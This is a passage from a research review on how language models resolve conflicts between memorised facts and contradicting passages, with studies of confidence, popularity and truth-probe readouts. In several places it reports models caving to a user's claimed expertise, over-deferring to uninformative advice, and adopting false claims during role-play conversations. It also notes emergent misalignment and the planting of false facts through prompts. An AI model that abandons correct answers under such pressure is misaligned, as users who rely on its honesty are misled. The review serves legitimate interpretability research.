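| Memory answer before the passage | Warsaw, 0.95 | Ghent, 0.30 |
| Context answer before the passage | Lisbon, 0.001 | Porto, 0.01 |
| Log-odds before the passage | 6.9 | 3.4 |
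| Memory answer after a weak passage (W = 2) | 99% | 80% |
| Memory answer after a stronger passage (W = 5) | 87% | 17% |
| Memory answer after a very strong passage (W = 9) | 10% | 0.4% |

The difference between the two subjects is largest for the middle passage. If W is very large, the model abandons its memory answer for both subjects, and confidence hardly matters. This could explain why popularity made almost no difference in four of the five models when Jeripity Venkata simply showed them the false sentence.

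The equation also shows that the probability of the memory answer isn't enough to predict resistance. A model that gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.95 will resist "Lisbon" less if it already gives "Lisbon" much of the remaining 0.05.

W also varies between models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured how far real scientific evidence moved models' log-odds towards the correct outcome. After 16 pieces of evidence, the odds of the correct outcome had risen on average by a factor of about 2.7 for Qwen3 and about 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. Two models with equal prior confidence could therefore respond differently to the same passage.

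Researchers usually plot the rate of following the passage against the probability of the memory answer, not against log-odds. If the memory and context answers are the only candidates, the equation predicts these rates:

| Probability of the memory answer before the passage | Follows passage if W = 0 | Follows passage if W = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 83% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 69% |
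| 0.99 | 1% | 17% |

The curve is a straight line when the passage has no weight. When the passage is convincing, the curve stays high for most of the range and then drops steeply as the model approaches certainty.

### Token probabilities in ClashEval

Wu, Wu and Zou's *ClashEval* tested six models from 2024 on 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, years, names and places. Each model answered first from memory and then with a document whose answer was either correct or altered. The researchers multiplied most numerical answers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names slightly, significantly or comically, so "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

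When the first answer was right and the document was wrong, Claude Opus followed the document 31% of the time and GPT-4o 61%. Token probabilities were available for three of the models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3). Wu and colleagues sorted these models' first answers into ten bins by probability and fitted straight lines.

In all six domains, models followed the document less often when their first answer had a higher probability. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. At −0.45, raising the probability of the first answer by 10 percentage points lowers the rate of following the document by 4.5 points.

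These slopes are roughly what the updating equation would give. A straight line fitted to ten equal bins of the predicted curve has a slope of −0.40 if W is 3 and −0.08 if W is 5. But the match is weak support for the equation, because a mixture of convincing and absurd documents could also produce shallow slopes, and straight-line fits can't show whether the real curve bends.

Wu and colleagues also used confidence to choose between each model's answers with and without the document, keeping whichever had the higher probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. Answers given with a document nearly always have high probabilities, and correcting for this by comparing percentiles raised accuracy to 75.4%. However, GPT-4o more often kept a wrong first answer when the document was right (8.5% of the time, up from 2.1%).

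ClashEval didn't measure popularity, so it can't show that confidence predicts resistance better than popularity does. As with PopQA, missing knowledge may also explain some of the slope, since the news questions were about events from March 2024 and a model could often only guess the answers.

Models also followed a document less as its answer moved further from the truth. In the updating equation, an absurd answer starts with a very low probability, which raises the log-odds in favour of memory. An absurd answer might also make the whole document seem unreliable, which would lower W. ClashEval doesn't separate these two effects.

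Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), the false documents about psychology were highly plausible. These documents misled models more than those in any other dataset, and models were least likely to point out the conflict when reading them. Every model kept its memory answer much more often when its explanation mentioned the conflict.

### Changes of mind

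Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, examined the shape of the confidence curve. They asked models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They calculated the model's confidence in its choice from the logits and rescaled it to match the model's actual accuracy.

A second message then described advice from another model and gave that model's accuracy. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could choose its answer and accuracy. It could agree, disagree or, in the neutral condition, give no answer. In half of the conditions, the message also hid the tested model's first answer.

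When the advice was neutral and the first answer was hidden, the model changed its answer less often as its confidence rose, and the rate fell roughly linearly (R² = 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit). The updating equation predicts a straight line when W is 0. The result matches this prediction only loosely, because the model sampled its answers from the original probabilities instead of the rescaled ones.

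With opposing advice, an S-shaped curve fitted the relationship between confidence and switching better (R² = 0.96) than a straight line did (0.69). The model nearly always switched when its confidence was below a certain level and seldom switched above it. This is consistent with the equation's prediction that confidence matters most near certainty when the opposing evidence is strong.

The weight the model gave the advice, W, equals the log-odds of the confidence level at which it switched half the time. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would give an adviser who is right 70% of the time a weight of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.8.

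| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal W | Confidence at which the model switched half the time | W implied by that confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.92 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 0.96 | 3.2 |

The model often deferred to an adviser who was right only half the time on a two-way choice, even though such advice provides no information. Across all accuracy levels, opposing advice changed the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it by close to the ideal amount (1.10 times). A contradiction in a prompt can therefore have far more influence than its stated reliability justifies.

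The model switched after opposing advice 85.0% of the time when its own first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time when it was visible. The questions and advice were the same in both cases, so prior confidence doesn't explain the gap. Seeing the first answer may help explain why Jeripity Venkata's models resisted more once they had answered first.

The model wasn't only copying its earlier answer. In a control task, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes put the wrong answer in its earlier turn. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time.

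This study gave the model short statements of advice rather than passages and had it choose between two numbers. Its results support the general shape of the curve, but the thresholds may not apply to a biography that gives a false birthplace.

### Facts that change

Training text can contain several answers to the same question, because the fact has changed or because people dispute it. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) expected this internal conflict to affect how models respond to a passage. Their dataset has 2,500 questions about stable facts, 2,495 about changing facts and 694 about disputed ones. The first two groups come from PopQA. They estimated how much a fact changes by counting how often editors had revised it in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

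Three models of about 7 billion parameters received a Wikipedia extract, either unchanged or with the answer replaced by a similar one. Llama-2 switched to the extract's answer in 78% of cases for stable facts, 61% for changing facts and 64% for disputed ones. The other two models also switched most often for stable facts.

The researchers then measured how far each extract shifted the distribution of Llama-2's answers. Among changing facts, the correlation with this shift was −0.27 for the number of edits, 0.10 for page views and 0.003 for semantic entropy. Extracts moved answers less for facts with more edits, while the model's uncertainty before reading the extract made no difference. Answers about popular subjects were slightly easier to move, although they are usually harder to move.

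A regression comparing cases where the model switched its answer with cases where it kept it did find the usual direction for popularity. The standardised coefficients were −0.08 for edits, −0.05 for subject popularity and 0.002 for semantic entropy. Together, the predictors explained only 14% of the variation. Augenstein, a co-author, later described changeability as the strongest and most consistent sign that a model would resist.

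Confidence may still matter despite this result. Without an extract, the models correctly answered only 7% to 13% of the questions about stable and changing facts. Most of their "memory answers" were wrong, and many were probably guesses, so the test included few firmly held facts.

The entropy measure is also unusual. It adds up log-probabilities for whole answers, so longer answers raise it. The reported averages are between 10 and 19, while the version that counts answers in each group can't exceed 2.3 for ten samples. A measure based on the probability of the memory answer might have given a different result.

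Jeripity Venkata tested changeability again on the 450 PopQA facts and found no effect. In a regression that included both measures, page views strongly predicted resistance (coefficient −0.92), but edits did not (0.02, p = 0.89). The two measures were uncorrelated (−0.002). Most of these facts were stable, such as a film's director, so edits would mostly reflect routine upkeep.

The experiments differ too much for this to be a clean failure to replicate. Jeripity Venkata counted edits to everything in the subject's entry, while Marjanović and colleagues counted only edits to the particular fact. The newer experiment also used much larger models and had them answer before seeing the false sentence. The results suggest that popularity matters more for stable facts, and that changeability might matter for facts that really change.

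### Stated confidence under conflict

A second paper, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), asked eight models to rate their own confidence. Its 200 PopQA questions covered 100 of the most popular subjects in the dataset and 100 of the least popular. In the main condition, the model again saw the contradicting source after its own answer, but this time it reasoned step by step and rated its confidence from 1 to 5 before giving a final answer.

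Among the obscure subjects, the rating did not correlate with popularity (r = −0.005) and correlated only weakly with whether the model had originally known the fact (r = 0.134, or about 2% of the variation). The rating also predicted the final answer for these subjects. Each extra point was associated with about 38% lower odds of following the false source, while popularity had no significant effect. Among the famous subjects, both the rating and popularity predicted the final answer.

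This is the most direct evidence that confidence carries information that popularity doesn't. But the model gave its rating after reading the source and writing out its reasoning, just before its final answer, so the rating doesn't measure prior confidence. A model that had already decided to give its memory answer might rate its confidence highly for that reason alone.

The comparison also puts popularity at a disadvantage because it measures popularity by page views, which barely track mentions among obscure subjects. A more accurate count of mentions might have predicted resistance better.

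The confidence ratings also had problems. Gemini chose the top rating 91% of the time. Claude's ratings had no overall correlation with its choices, because it often followed the source confidently even when told to use its own knowledge. The main analysis also left out replies that gave neither answer, which made up 22% to 51% of replies about obscure subjects, depending on the model.

### When popularity can stand in for confidence

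Popularity is a reasonable stand-in when researchers compare very famous subjects with very obscure ones, using stable facts of the same kind. It is less useful for ranking individual facts, because some facts about famous subjects are rarely mentioned. Many pages give Curie's birthplace, but probably few name her first landlord.

Ni and colleagues measured this difference. They asked six models who directed a film or performed a song, and asked three of those models where a basketball player was born. For each question, they counted the Wikipedia pages that mention both the subject and the model's answer, and estimated the subject's fame from the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it.

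For films, the number of shared pages correlated with answer probability at 0.17 to 0.60, depending on the model, after controlling for the fame of the subject and of the answer. The subject's own fame correlated with answer probability at only about 0.1. The results for songs were similar.

For birthplaces, by contrast, the subject's fame correlated with confidence at 0.15 to 0.26, while the number of shared pages correlated little or not at all in two of the three models. Players and their birthplaces seldom appear on the same page, so the counts varied little. For questions like those about Curie and Durrow, fame may therefore be the better of the two proxies, though still a weak one. High confidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since the models were also often confident in popular wrong answers.

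Popularity may also carry information that a single probability leaves out. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) distinguishes what a model believes from how strongly that belief resists new evidence, using ideal predictions about coin tosses as a reference. If a learner starts with no preference and sees k heads in n tosses, it should assign a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next toss.

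A frequently mentioned fact could resist a passage more than a rare one, even when the model gives both answers the same probability, if language models behave at all like learners predicting coin tosses. Suppose one learner has seen 7 heads in 8 tosses and another has seen 799 in 998, and both give the next head a probability of 0.80. After ten tails in a row, the first learner's probability falls to 0.40 and the second's only to 0.79. Testing this in language models would require comparing popular and obscure facts that the model is equally confident about before it reads the passage.

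Popularity predicts resistance least reliably for famous facts that people dispute or that change over time. Copernicus is very famous, but people have long disagreed about whether to call him Polish or German. Suppose a model gives "Polish" a probability of 0.6, "German" 0.3 and "Spanish" 0.001. Under the updating equation with W = 5, the model would keep "Polish" about 1% of the time against a passage that calls him German and 80% of the time against one that calls him Spanish, even though his popularity is the same in both cases.

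The DynamicQA results don't fit this prediction well. The dataset's passages on disputed facts gave answers that Wikipedia editors had argued for, yet all three models switched answers less often for those facts than for stable ones. But the questions about disputed facts came from different articles and took a different form, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dispute.

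## What do truth readouts follow when the context disagrees with what the model knows?

Truth readouts respond to context, but they don't consistently follow it. Putting a premise before a statement has shifted them, and long conversations have reversed them, mainly for statements about the conversation's topic. The readouts mostly followed the model's own knowledge when researchers had a model play a historical figure or put a false fact in its prompt. Only three of these studies tested a label-free readout, and none varied how popular the subjects of the statements were.

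### Premises placed before a hypothesis

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how a premise changes the readout of a hypothesis that follows it. One of their two datasets was drawn from SNLI, a collection of picture captions. In it, the premise describes a picture, such as one of children playing in water, and the hypothesis makes a further claim about the picture, such as that the children are wet. The model can't see the picture and has no memory of it, so it has to rely on the premise or guess.

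The other dataset, EntailmentBank, contains grade-school science questions that the model may already be able to answer. One question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in the winter there. The hypothesis gives one of the two answers, and the premises support "December" and contradict "June".

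The researchers affirmed each premise by calling it correct or denied it by calling it incorrect. They also tested hypotheses with no premise, with an unrelated premise, and with a premise scrambled into random letters. Denying a true science premise is the closest match to showing the model a contradicting passage, because the model may know the premise that the prompt labels incorrect. But the denial doesn't give an alternative answer, unlike the Lisbon biography, which gives one for Curie.

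They fitted four linear probes to activations from Llama-2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Logistic regression and mass-mean probing need labels, while CCS and a variant they introduced, contrast-consistent reflection (CCR), do not. Mass-mean probing takes the truth direction to be the line from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. CCR looks for a plane across which the two activations of each contrast pair mirror each other. They fitted each probe once on hypotheses alone and once on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises.

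The table gives the average probability that an answer is correct, for Llama-2-7b on the science questions. Each probe comes from the layer where it was most accurate. With no premise, every readout averaged 0.50 across supported and contradicted answers combined.

| Readout | Supported answer, premise affirmed | Supported answer, premise denied | Contradicted answer, premise denied | Contradicted answer, premise affirmed |
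|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, fitted without premises | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| CCS, fitted with premises | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Logistic regression, fitted without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Logistic regression, fitted with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| The model's own output | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

Affirmed premises moved every readout in the direction they supported. Denying the same premises removed most of that movement but didn't reverse the average verdict. In this experiment, the model's output probabilities showed the same pattern as the probes.

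Affirmed premises moved CCS by about 0.08 in each direction when the data used to fit the probe had no premises, and by about 0.36 when it did. A CCS probe fitted on the Curie and Durrow questions alone might therefore seem to follow memory much more than one fitted with the biographies included, even in the same model.

Schouten and colleagues also looked for a layer where a probe was accurate even though the premises did not affect it, since such a layer might show how the model assesses a hypothesis before the premise has any influence. On the science questions, the premises affected the probe at every layer where it beat chance. On the picture captions, one CCR probe was 63% accurate with no sensitivity to premises, but the wording of a hypothesis often gives away its label in this dataset, which is a known flaw.

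### Two opposed error scores

A model can respond consistently to a denied premise in either of two ways. It can take the denial at face value, so that a supporting premise stops supporting the hypothesis or even counts against it. Or it can use its own view of the premise and ignore what the prompt says about it. Schouten and colleagues defined an error score for each, which they call E3 and E4. Both use the premise effect (PE), the change in a hypothesis's probability when the prompt adds the affirmed premise:

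PE = p(affirmed) − p(no premise)

E3 = max{(p(denied) − p(no premise)) / PE, 0}

E4 = |(p(denied) − p(affirmed)) / PE|

E3 is zero for a readout that takes assertions at face value, and E4 is zero for a readout that depends only on the model's own view of the premise. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.50 alone and 0.80 after an affirmed premise, so that PE is 0.30:

| Probability after the denied premise | E3 | E4 | Interpretation |
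|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 1.33 | Takes the denial at face value |
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Partly responds to the denial |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0 | Ignores the denial |
| 0.90 | 1.33 | 0.33 | Inconsistent either way |

The two scores always add up to at least 1, so no readout that responds to premises can do well on both.

On the science questions, CCS fitted with premises had an E3 of 0.05 and an E4 of 1.20 in Llama-2-7b. Its readouts almost entirely followed what the context asserted, even though the denied premises were true. CCS fitted without premises scored 0.79 and 0.91, which doesn't closely match following either context or memory.

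The picture captions gave the opposite result. CCS fitted with premises had an E3 of 0.80 and an E4 of 0.28. A supported hypothesis kept a probability of 0.82 after the prompt called the description incorrect, compared with 0.87 after it called the description correct. The probe probably responded to how well the description and the hypothesis fitted together, and was barely affected by the word "incorrect". The scores could also be read as reliance on the model's own view of the picture, but the model had never seen it. A low E4 is therefore not enough to show that a readout follows memory.

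Post-training may also affect whether readouts follow the context. Schouten and colleagues compared OLMo-7B with its instruction-tuned version and found that probes on the tuned version's later layers were much more sensitive to whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when those assertions conflict with the model's own evaluation. If this holds for other models, readouts from chat models should follow a contradicting passage more than readouts from base models do.

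### Unrelated premises

Adding a passage can change a readout whether or not the passage is relevant to the question. In Llama-2-7b, the outputs of probes fitted without premises changed about as much after an unrelated premise as after the relevant one. The average ratio of the two changes ranged from 0.79 to 1.22 across the four probes and two datasets. Premises made of random letters had a similar effect.

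Fitting with premises lowered the ratio for unrelated premises to between 0.55 and 0.79, which is still large. The ratio for CCS fitted without premises overstates the problem, because the relevant premises moved that probe very little. Even so, a change in a CCS readout after the Lisbon biography would mean little without a comparison passage on another subject.

However, the model seems to use a premise's position along the probe directions when it processes a hypothesis, so the response to relevant premises isn't just noise. In Llama-2-13b, shifting the activations of affirmed premises towards the false end of a probe's direction, without changing the text, lowered the probability of supported hypotheses by up to about ten percentage points and raised that of contradicted hypotheses. This worked better with the CCR direction, which is found without labels, than with the one from logistic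 regression.

### Passages that contradict memory

*How Context Shapes Truth* used the contradicting and agreeing passages that Xie and colleagues had generated. For each statement, the experimenters computed a truth vector by subtracting the model's activation just before it gave a false answer from its activation just before it gave a true one. They did this with and without the passage in the prompt, then measured the angle between the two vectors.

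In all four models, contradicting passages turned the vector further than agreeing ones did. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a contradicting passage turned it 13 to 22 degrees more than various kinds of irrelevant text did, whereas an agreeing passage turned it between 10 degrees less and 2 degrees more. However, the angle doesn't show which answer the readout marks as true. A readout fitted without the passage would change its classification of a statement only if the vector turned by more than 90 degrees. The average angle was near 90 degrees in the early layers and fell sharply in the middle ones, where truth probes tend to work best.

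These results call for further caution because the truth vectors need labels and the models may not have held the memories that the passages contradict. Xie and colleagues built the passages around other models' answers. Because the prompt specified which answer to give, the model's answers couldn't show which source it would otherwise have followed. How far the truth vectors turned had no consistent relation to changes in the model's probabilities for "True" and "False". A truth direction can also change when the prompt adds no information. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that asking a model to judge whether a statement was correct significantly altered the direction.

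A different approach is to fit a probe on facts from memory and test whether it also works on facts from a passage. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted several kinds of probe on short, labelled statements about subjects such as cities, animals and inventors. They then applied the probes to Llama-3.1-8B as it processed answers to questions about a passage, and summaries of news articles. The probes distinguished true answers and summaries from false ones better than chance.

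For the questions, the passage and the model's memory presumably agreed in most cases, so a probe could have succeeded by following either. The news summaries are more informative because the model is unlikely to remember the details of most of the articles. A direction fitted on memorised facts can apparently also pick out claims that a text supports, at least when the model has little relevant memory. None of the passages contradicted a fact the model knew, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probe would follow the passage or memory when they conflict.

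Bao and colleagues showed the model five worked examples before a multiple-choice question, either all correct or with three wrong answers. The probes classified the final answer almost equally well in both cases. However, the wrong answers were to other questions, and a false claim about the question itself could have a different effect.

### Conversations that reverse a readout

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report the clearest reversals in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes-or-no questions, gave Gemma 3 27B both possible answers to each, and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They then fit a factuality direction to labeled activations from general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

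They first tested the direction with an "opposite day" prompt, which instructed the model to answer every question wrongly. After a few examples, the direction scored false answers as more factual than true ones. They suspected that it had been tracking which answer was appropriate to give, so they refitted it with opposite-day prompts in the training data so that it would identify factual answers whether or not the prompt called for wrong ones.

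They next put whole conversations before the questions. One was a published conversation with another model about whether it was conscious. In the other, the model's character praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. For each question, the researchers subtracted the false answer's score from the factual answer's, then added up the differences to get a margin. A negative margin means the readout mostly favours the false answers.

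The margin for general questions stayed roughly constant through both conversations. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it turned negative, even though the direction had been robust to opposite day. The model's spoken answers changed too, as its accuracy on each set of questions shows:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
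|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The consciousness conversation produced a similar reversal whether or not Gemma had written the replies. In a scripted argument between two models, the readout swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. When the chakras character criticised its earlier claims in a final exchange, the readout moved partway back.

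Explicit fiction had much less effect. After a story about a civilisation living inside the sun, the readout for questions on that topic barely moved. A story about a language model that shared Gemma's name and became conscious moved the readout somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the readout shifts to fit the role the model is playing, and that the model's underlying knowledge may not have changed. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change.

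This is strong evidence that a readout can follow context, but it is hard to apply to a passage about Curie. A biography that gives the wrong birthplace is more like the stories than the conversations, because the model isn't making the claim. Also, a model's answer about whether it has conscious experiences probably depends more on post-training than on how often a fact appeared in its training text.

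### CCS after a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues also tested CCS, which gave less orderly results than the labelled readout. They ran it 100 times on Gemma's middle layer and kept the 70 runs that correctly classified at least 90% of held-out general questions without a preceding conversation. This selection used labels and also determined which end of each direction counted as true.

These runs usually did better than chance on questions about consciousness and chakras when the prompt contained no conversation, and worse than chance after the conversations. That looks like the reversal in the labelled readout. But many of the runs also fell below chance on general questions after a conversation, although neither conversation gave the model any reason to answer differently about sound in a vacuum.

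The CCS directions therefore seem to have failed more generally. A score below chance on chakra questions could mean that CCS had started to follow the conversation, or that the conversation had changed some other feature that CCS was using. The second explanation is hard to dismiss, because Gemma still answered 95% of the general questions correctly. If CCS reverses after a contradicting passage, researchers would need to check that it still works on facts the passage doesn't mention.

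### Historical roles and users' opinions

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found little sign that truth readouts follow the role a model is playing. If they did, outdated beliefs should score as true when the model plays Aristotle or Darwin. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five generic characters from past eras, and fitted truth probes using labelled data. For each character, they compared false statements the character would have believed, such as that the aether carries light waves, with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

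With only a system prompt, which sets instructions before the conversation begins, the model identified itself as the character in every test. The truth probes' scores shifted only slightly. For all 15 characters, the probes gave higher scores to falsehoods the character would have believed than to the matched falsehoods, but the gap was small. Examples of the character's answers in the prompt had a similar but smaller effect.

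Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers also made little difference. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, the score for believed falsehoods rose by 0.05. When researchers presented such a claim as the fine-tuned model's own and then challenged it, the model stood by the claim only 14% of the time. More intensive character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model then stood by the claim 62% of the time. Probe scores changed most in models with emergent misalignment, a broad tendency towards harmful behaviour that can follow from training on a narrow set of harmful examples. In the Llama version, the score for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

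It isn't clear why a conversation about chakras reversed Gemma's readout but playing Darwin barely moved Llama's. Sturgeon and colleagues read activations from statements in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues read them from answers in the model's turn. However, Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved their statements to the model's turn. The model, the topic and the length of the role-play also differed. The conversations built up a case over several turns, whereas the character prompt contained no argument for the aether. Running the same questions through both set-ups would help separate these explanations.

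Truth readouts follow a different pattern when the context contains a user's opinion. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used labelled examples to fit probes for five kinds of truth, including facts about fictional worlds. Probes fitted on one kind worked well on the others, so a readout fitted on real facts also tends to score "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true. They then collected cases in which a user claimed expertise, stated an answer to a science question, and got the model to abandon its original answer.

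The probes largely failed to distinguish these abandoned positions from cases where the model had kept its answer, with an AUROC of about 0.55. (AUROC is the chance that a readout ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The probes did about as badly when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest and the researchers labeled true statements as the lies. A readout of truth would have scored near 0 on those labels, and a readout of what the prompt called for near 1, so the probes tracked neither.

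A probe fitted on all the datasets together worked well on every one, so the activations did contain the information. The ordinary probes also did better on the user-opinion cases before post-training, reaching 0.74 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 0.59 afterwards. A readout that seems to stop following the model's memory may just be using a direction that doesn't suit the new kind of prompt.

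### False facts in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a different kind of label-free readout, based on a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into the words they push the model towards. The lens is fitted on ordinary text, and the readout measures how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" come up. Researchers choose the words but don't have to label any statements as true or false.

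One experiment put invented facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. Words for falsehood were much stronger in the unmodified model's readout than when the prompt contained no fact. The model was reading replies that asserted the false fact, written by a version of the model trained to accept such facts. The result was similar when it read only the prompt. This readout therefore followed memory, or at least reflected a conflict between the context and memory.

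The unmodified model's answers sometimes agreed with the false fact, but those that did nearly always attributed it to the prompt. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt, the readout for new false facts fell to about the level for true ones. Whether a readout follows context can therefore depend on how the model has learned to treat its prompt.

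### How readouts compare with spoken answers

A readout is most useful when it reveals something that the model's answers don't. The studies differ on whether the two move together.

| Study | Readout | Label-free? | Effect on the readout | Effect on the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schouten and colleagues | CCS and CCR | Yes | Moved with the premise | Output probabilities moved the same way |
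| Schouten and colleagues | Logistic regression and mass-mean | No | Moved with the premise | Output probabilities moved the same way |
| *How Context Shapes Truth* | Truth vector | No | Turned more after contradiction | The prompt dictated the answer |
| Bao and colleagues | Several supervised probes | No | Worked on passages, with no conflict tested | The researchers supplied the answers |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Logistic regression | No | Reversed on the conversation's topic | Became mostly wrong on the topic |
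| Lampinen and colleagues | CCS | Yes | Often fell below chance, even on general questions | Stayed accurate on general questions |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Logistic regression | No | Barely moved under a character prompt | Changed to fit the character |
| Ying and colleagues | Logistic regression | No | Fell to near chance | Changed to match the user's opinion |
| Sutradhar and Roger | Count of falsehood words | Yes | Registered the prompt's fact as false | Sometimes accepted the fact, citing the prompt |

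In the experiments on premises and conversations, a readout that follows context may reflect only the answer the model is about to give or has just given. The role-play and false-fact experiments show that a readout can stay close to memory while the model gives a different answer. Among the label-free readouts, only the count of falsehood words did this, and it works quite differently from CCS.

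These experiments covered subjects from the seasons in New York to the model's own consciousness, but no study compared famous subjects with obscure ones under the same kind of context. Sutradhar and Roger came closest, sorting their false facts by how strongly they clashed with what the model already knew. So a difference between two studies might be due to how well the models knew the facts, or equally to the prompt, the probe or the model.

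## Do truth readouts treat familiar and unfamiliar subjects differently?

Truth readouts treat familiar and unfamiliar subjects differently, even when no passage contradicts the model. The clearest evidence is that probes can detect wrong answers fairly well when the model is guessing about a subject it barely knows, but poorly when the wrong answer comes from real associations with a well-known subject. In experiments with fictional and made-up names, familiarity strongly affected models' answers but had no consistent effect on probes. Most probes in this research needed labels, and no experiment compared CCS on famous and obscure subjects.

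### Real, fictional and made-up names

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models with four kinds of statement. True statements include "The city of Surat is located in India", and false ones put real cities in the wrong country. Fictional statements, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", concern things that don't exist but that a model has probably read about. Synthetic statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", use names that a program assembled from common letter sequences. The researchers checked databases and the web to make sure these names were new. They also built similar sets about drugs and word meanings.

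The measure of name familiarity is the average probability each model gave to the tokens in the names. For Llama-3.3-70B on the city statements, the average was 0.25 for true statements, 0.24 for false, 0.18 for fictional and 0.02 for synthetic. The measure easily separates synthetic names from the rest but barely distinguishes true statements from false ones. For drugs, the fictional names were nearly as unfamiliar as the synthetic ones (0.06 against 0.03, with true statements at 0.39), so the drug set is a weaker test of familiarity.

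The researchers then tested whether treating fictional or synthetic statements as true would make a model stop treating real facts as true. In the prompting version, they asked each model to label a true statement as true, false or neither, first on its own and then after 100 fictional or synthetic statements. Of the city facts they had first labelled true, the models typically changed their label for just over half after synthetic statements and for 27% after fictional ones, or 17% if all of the fictional statements were correct within their fictional worlds.

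The order of the conditions stayed much the same when the prompt contained only 20 or 50 statements. It also held when the comparison prompt contained true statements instead of none, so extra text alone doesn't explain the difference. However, answering "neither true nor false" counted as giving up a fact. A hundred meaningless sentences might make "neither" look like the expected answer without changing what the model would otherwise say about Surat.

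The probing version changes the probe and leaves the model's input alone. Dies and colleagues first fitted a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one group of fictional or synthetic statements as true, refitted the probe, and counted how many real facts it no longer classified as true. As a control, they did the same with random activations statistically similar to real ones. The table gives the percentage of previously accepted facts that the refitted probe rejected, across all 21 models.

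| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Drugs | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, spelled like real names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Synthetic, spelled like fictional names | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Fictional | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Fictional, correct within the fiction | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| Random activations | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

The probes rejected few facts in any condition. Synthetic statements had more effect than fictional ones for drugs, less for cities and about the same for word meanings. Random activations, which have no meaning, had about as much effect as either. These results don't support the idea that unfamiliar material disturbs truth probes more than familiar material does.

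An earlier version of the paper, with 16 models, reported a large difference for word meanings. After the synthetic statements were relabelled "true", the probe rejected 47% of the facts it had previously accepted, compared with 6% after the fictional statements were relabelled. The results may have changed because the design did. The earlier version had only one group of synthetic statements, so a probe could fit the new labels by classifying all unfamiliar names as true. The later version added a second group and always left one of the two labelled "not true", which makes that shortcut much less useful.

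Spelling also matters. The refitted probes accepted between 52% and 63% of the real facts they had previously rejected after the researchers relabelled synthetic names spelled like real ones, but only 23% to 44% after they relabelled synthetic names spelled like fictional ones. Both kinds of name were about equally unfamiliar to the models, so familiarity can't explain this difference.

A more basic obstacle to applying this study to Curie and Durrow is that it varied the familiarity of the added statements, while the facts it tested were all real. It therefore tested whether unfamiliar material disrupts what a model accepts, not whether the model's beliefs about unfamiliar subjects are easier to disrupt. Synthetic names also differ from rare real ones. A model's training data may include a few pages about Durrow, so the model may have a memory answer, but the data include nothing about Norminsk,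 and no answer about Norminsk would be correct.

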